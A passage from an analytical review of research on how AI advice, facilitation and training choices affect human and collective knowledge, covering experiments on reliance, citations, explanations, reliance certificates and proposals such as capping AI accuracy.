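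The next table shows the final weight of the town's first estimates when the AI's training gives the town its fair share of two-thirds. In each revision, people in one place give the AI's output 90 percent of the weight, and people in the other give it 10 percent.

| | Village relies heavily on the AI | Town relies heavily on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | 83% | 55% |
| Slow updating (ρ = 0.99) | 68% | 66% |

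With fast updating, both results are further from 67 percent than the 78 percent people reach without AI. When the villagers rely on the AI, their estimates soon disappear from their conversations, and the AI trains on its own earlier output. Giving the village more weight in training would correct this case but make the other worse. An AI that updates slowly stays close to the first estimates, which people made before they could influence one another.

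Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates faster than a certain speed, no range of training weights improves on having no AI across all the patterns of reliance and levels of segregation they consider. Below that speed, some range does. A fast AI could still help if its developers knew who relied on it and who talked to whom, and could adjust the weights to match.

The result favours slow updating partly because nobody in the model learns anything new after making a first estimate. Real developers have to add new facts, such as a change in visa rules, and a system that updates slowly will keep giving outdated ones. The threshold is also not a number of months that a developer could use to plan the next round of training.

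Local AI systems avoid some of these problems. Suppose the townspeople have measured the aquifer and the villagers have measured the river. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine one system trained only on the townspeople's beliefs about the aquifer and another trained only on the villagers' beliefs about the river. They assume that each system has the most influence in the place that supplies its information. People then learn better about both topics than they would without AI. Replacing the two systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. Giving the town more weight in the global system improves learning about the aquifer but worsens learning about the river.

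This conclusion depends on the global system using the same weights for every topic. The analysis also treats people who know nothing about a topic as believing the answer is zero, although in practice they would probably say nothing. A large language model could learn to rely on townspeople about the aquifer and villagers about the river, which would give it some of the advantages of local systems. Acemoglu and colleagues leave mixtures of global and local systems for future research.

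### Helping a group use what its members know

A model can also help people combine what they know without giving them an answer. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system tested with 5,734 people. As *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains, participants write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafts several statements of what they have in common, and they vote for the one they prefer. It then revises the winning statement in response to their criticisms, and they vote again.

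Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Their views also moved closer together. That may be valuable in politics, but agreement on a question such as the voting age doesn't show that the group is right.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used a task with a right answer. They divided 414 people into 138 groups of three, and each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Each candidate had ten ratings. All three members saw the same four, and each member also saw two that the others could not. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to a different person. The group could identify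 the best candidate only by sharing what its members knew.

The researchers randomly assigned the groups to three conditions. Some discussed the choice in an online chat without help, some had an AI facilitator that wrote to each member privately, and some had one that wrote to the whole group. The facilitator, based on GPT-5, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when people seemed to agree too quickly. It was not given the ratings or the name of the best candidate.

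Without help, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33 percent), compared with 26 of 46 (57 percent) in each of the other two conditions. Groups with the facilitator that wrote to everyone also shared more of the private ratings for the best candidate, an average of 2.3 out of six compared with 1.7 without help. The gain in correct decisions may be partly due to better agreement rather than better information, because a group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous.

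*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with 281 groups of five, had a less encouraging result. The groups chose a city for a sporting event, some of them with GPT-4o as a facilitator. GPT-4o got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved their decisions. GPT-4o is an older model, and it sent a message every 90 seconds instead of waiting until one seemed useful. The information people started with was also different. In the hiring task each member's information favoured a different candidate, so they had something to argue about, whereas in the city task everyone's information favoured the same wrong city. People who have all consulted the same model before a meeting are in much the same position when the model is wrong.

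## Proposals for keeping AI-mediated knowledge trustworthy

The AI facilitator in the hiring experiment left the decision to the group. Other proposals are also meant to keep people doing part of the work, but they differ on which part matters most: understanding the answer, taking responsibility for it, noticing when it is wrong, or adding to the knowledge everyone draws on.

### Understanding before output

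Hila proposes measures at three levels, starting with how each person uses a model. Suppose a trainee at the tax office has to write a letter about home-office expenses. She can ask the model to write it, or she can work out what the statute allows, asking the model to explain whatever she doesn't follow, before writing the letter herself. Hila wants her to do the second, even though it takes longer. He draws on psychological research on delayed gratification and on virtue epistemology, which judges thinkers by traits such as intellectual humility and gullibility. He also thinks that people who use chatbots this way could learn far more than before, because they can ask about the exact step that confuses them.

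Hila reports no test of this advice. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on steering learners that Contractor and Reyes collected. In most of them, steering raised later scores. But researchers did the steering in those experiments, while Hila relies on users to put off the quick answer, and busy users like the travel agent with forty messages waiting have good reasons not to.

Users who want to change how a model informs them may lack the means. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, studied the instructions that people share online to make chatbots cite reputable sources or admit uncertainty. People copied these instructions because they trusted whoever posted them, not because anyone had measured whether they worked. Clark and colleagues also examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies and features, and found no tool that let users check whether a model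 had followed such preferences.

### Someone who answers for the result

Since self-control often fails, Hila also wants institutions to set norms. Public libraries would publish guidance on good and harmful uses, employers would do the same for their staff, and people would openly disapprove of harmful uses. The proposal relies on people's strong tendency to do what those around them do, which could also undermine it in an office where most advisers already skip reading the statute.

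A stricter norm would require a named person to understand each result and take responsibility for it. Sparrow and Flenady similarly demand that someone vouch for a model's output.

Courts and tribunals already assign responsibility for some AI errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts in several countries have also punished lawyers for filing documents with invented citations, treating these as the lawyers' failures to verify rather than excusable errors by a tool.

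Making people liable for errors gives them more reason to check a model's answers. The travel agent stopped checking once the model's accuracy passed 97.5 percent because she counted only her own £100 loss from a wrong answer. If she also had to cover her client's £300 loss, checking would be worthwhile until accuracy passed about 99.4 percent. But liability only covers mistakes that somebody notices and traces back to her. It gives her no reason to tell colleagues when a rule has changed, and it can't help her recognise an error if she no longer knows much about visas. Her employer could protect that knowledge more directly by making her explain each answer before sending it, but this would take considerable time. The court cases show who pays for errors, but not whether fewer errors now reach clients.

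### Rules built into models or set by law

Hila's third level is binding rules. Laws could require models to steer people towards beneficial uses, organisations could forbid harmful uses, and developers could build rules into the models. He urges caution about legislation and thinks the case for it is strongest in sensitive settings such as schools. These proposals are also untested.

As an example of rules built into models, he cites Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. The current principles are in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which covers the company's general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems grow more capable and influential. It therefore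 wants its model Claude to be truthful, calibrated and non-manipulative, among other things.

Anthropic mostly avoids the hard-coded "dos and don'ts" that Hila suggests. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company reserves fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. For example, a ban on giving students finished answers could also stop a teacher from getting an answer key.

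OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, rank instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a "chain of command". *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this arrangement by appealing to human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Autonomy conflicts with Hila's aims when a user tells a model to skip the explanation, because she is exercising her freedom but may be giving up understanding that other people will later depend on.

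A company can avoid this conflict by leaving the choice to the user. OpenAI did so in 2025 with study mode, which made ChatGPT ask guiding questions before giving answers. Students could switch it off at any time. The tutor that Bastani and colleagues tested worked similarly and did not lower exam scores. But its users could not switch to the plain chatbot during the sessions, so the trial can't show how many would have stayed with the tutor.

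European law mostly deals with what people know about the AI they use. Blanchard and colleagues note that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires transparency towards users and identifiable AI-generated content. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 also required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". But an adviser who knows exactly what a language model is could still rely on its answer to a legal question without reading the relevant statute.

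A model could also keep people involved by sometimes declining to advise them. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment in which people made personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or withheld it on a random subset of decisions. The advice was sound in both cases. Withholding some of it made self-rated experts more likely to accept the rest, but tended to make others less likely to accept it. A law requiring every model to withhold advice equally often could therefore lead beginners to reject good advice.

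### Warnings, explanations and citations

Even a very accurate model may not make its users accurate. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. These participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used their ordinary resources. Designers have therefore looked for ways to present answers so that people can better decide when to rely on them.

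Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three of these proposals on 400 Americans. Each person answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the advice as the model had written it. The others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the words generated with the lowest confidence highlighted, or without the final answer, so that they had to work it out from the reasoning.

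A useful measure should raise the rate at which people follow right advice relative to wrong advice. Suppose people follow 60 percent of right advice and 40 percent of wrong advice, and a warning lowers these figures to 45 and 30 percent. They now accept fewer errors, but they are still one and a half times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice, so they are no better at telling the two apart. Bo and colleagues found that the three measures generally had a similar effect. Only the reminder significantly improved this ratio, and only on the logic questions.

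Advice that was right half the time raised accuracy on those questions from 36 to 46 percent. If people had followed the advice exactly when it was right and they were wrong, accuracy would have reached 62 percent. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made a good decision. The reminder may also become less effective with daily use, since each participant saw it only four times and people learn to ignore warnings they see every day. In a study of medical students that Blanchard and colleagues review, ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes did not change how the students used its diagnostic advice.

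Blanchard and colleagues help explain such results by distinguishing cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that only make it feel complete. For example, a passenger can check what a chatbot said about refunds against a link to the airline's policy, but not against a paragraph about why the airline is so generous. In the research they review, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or visible inconsistencies, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail also looked promising.

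This fits the travel agent's rule for when to check. A link lowers *c*, the effort a check takes. She learns from a specific warning that *r*, the chance that the model is right, is lower for this question, while a general warning gives her little information about *c* or *r*. But few studies have measured whether people doubted or checked an answer before relying on it, so researchers often have to infer those steps from the final decision.

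Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They asked high school graduates to judge whether a model had correctly answered eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgment. The model had answered four of the eight correctly. The percentages below are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

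| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers but hardly any more wrong ones, and they judged 60 percent of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw both sides. With only 25 people per group, several of these differences could be due to chance. Showing arguments on both sides is still worth testing in a larger trial, partly because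 it supplies some of the disagreement that Mercier and Sperber think good reasoning needs.

Citations should make answers easier to check, but they can also make answers more convincing to people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. They checked citations on just under 10 percent of the answers that had any, where checking meant only hovering over a link to see its address.

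Some participants got links taken at random from other people's questions. According to the paper's abstract, even these links raised trust, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, and the main text directly compares random links with no links only for answers whose links people had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without links, and the difference could be due to chance. Clark and colleagues repeat the abstract's claim, but their paper is not additional evidence because it relies on the same experiment.

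The researchers found the links by searching the web for text the chatbot had already written, so even the relevant links did not show where the answers came from. Such a link can help a reader check a claim, but it cannot show that the model relied on the page, which matters if the reader wants to trace the claim back to someone who had the evidence.

### Grading a single recommendation

Some questions have no obvious source for checking the answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for a college student. For these cases, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate", which grades a recommendation by how consistently a model gives it when the question changes.

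| Tier | Change to the question | Grade if the answer first changes here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: the model answers it ten more times | No warrant |
| 1 | Same choice in different words, or with the options in reverse order | No warrant |
| 2 | A narrower case, such as engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| 3 | A broader or related case, such as high-school students | Basic warrant |

If the answer never changes, the recommendation gets the top grade, strong warrant. The tested version used about 30 queries, and a single reversal lowered the grade. The grade therefore depends partly on the number of queries. A model with an independent 5 percent chance of reversing itself on each query would pass all 30 only about 21 percent of the time.

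Vardi and Sedoc tested the grades on 40 questions that experts had already sorted into the four grades. The certificates matched the experts between 30 and 60 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 25 percent by chance. On 100 other questions, people agreed with one another more about recommendations with higher grades, for six of the seven models tested. The grades also revealed instability that the models' stated confidence did not. Two models reported 100 percent confidence about whether a musician should prefer selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, yet both changed their answer when asked again.

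The certificate measures whether a model's answers are robust, not whether they are warranted. Vardi and Sedoc borrow from philosophers, including Sosa, who hold that a well-founded belief must be *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Testing for safety would mean considering situations in which the facts were slightly different and asking whether the belief would still be true. The certificate's test keeps the facts fixed, varies the question, and records whether the answer stays the same. If a model has learned an outdated drug dose and recommends it however anyone asks, the recommendation gets the top grade.

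Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything, and they distinguish the certificate from the warrant it is evidence for. But they leave "support" undefined, so the certificate by itself measures only robustness. It becomes evidence of warrant only if there is a separate reason to think the model's stable answers tend to be right. Their expert questions provide a little evidence of this. Where the experts had a preferred answer and the certificate's grade was above "no warrant", the model's answer always agreed with theirs. Agreement among ordinary people is weaker evidence, since people and models can share a popular mistake.

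The certificate may be most useful when a recommendation gets only conditional warrant. If the certificate shows that the answer reverses for engineering students, the parent knows to ask what her daughter will study. This is more specific help than a warning that AI can be wrong. Vardi and Sedoc have not tested whether people who see a certificate make better decisions.

### Limiting accuracy or pooling knowledge

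Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar describe a problem in which advice does harm because it is accurate, so better certificates and citations would not solve it. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) sets out a policy based on their model, with a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personal recommendations followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

The moratorium is for communities that have already lost too much knowledge for a cap alone to work. When effort is elastic enough to create a tipping point, more accurate advice raises that point, so the apple growers' knowledge may be below it with a capped app but above it with no app. The growers would then have to do without the app until they had rebuilt enough knowledge to stay above the tipping point with the capped version. If their knowledge were below the tipping point even without the app, a moratorium would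 come too late.

An obvious objection to withholding accurate advice is that it harms people now. The example valley from the earlier table of payoffs shows roughly how large this harm could be. Effort there has an elasticity of only 1, so there is no tipping point and a cap alone is enough. Suppose the growers have long used an app with a precision of 4, which gives them a payoff of 0.269, and a regulator cuts its precision to 0.5. In the first season their payoff drops by a fifth, to 0.216, because they lose good advice before they have rebuilt any general knowledge. They are worse off for three seasons and better off from the fourth, and their payoff eventually reaches 0.414. If the advice were about cancer instead of apple trees, some of the people harmed would die before the benefits arrived.

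The harm is also more certain than the benefit, which depends on an unmeasured elasticity and on how much general knowledge AI systems themselves supply. Kallel and El Louadi consider the remedy politically infeasible. Each person gains from a more accurate model whatever others do, and many could evade a cap by running a model on their own computers. A hospital could avoid much of the harm by making trainees commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's, which delays accurate advice by a few minutes instead of withholding it. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered alone first, so it can't show how much answering first helps.

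Kallel and El Louadi agree with MIT that pooling human knowledge better is valuable. MIT associates this with public forums, professional networks and open repositories. Travel agents, for example, could record every model error they catch in a database that the whole trade can search. This would help their clients immediately and take nothing away from anyone. But recording an error takes an agent a few minutes and mostly benefits her competitors, so her employer or a trade association would probably have to pay her to do it.
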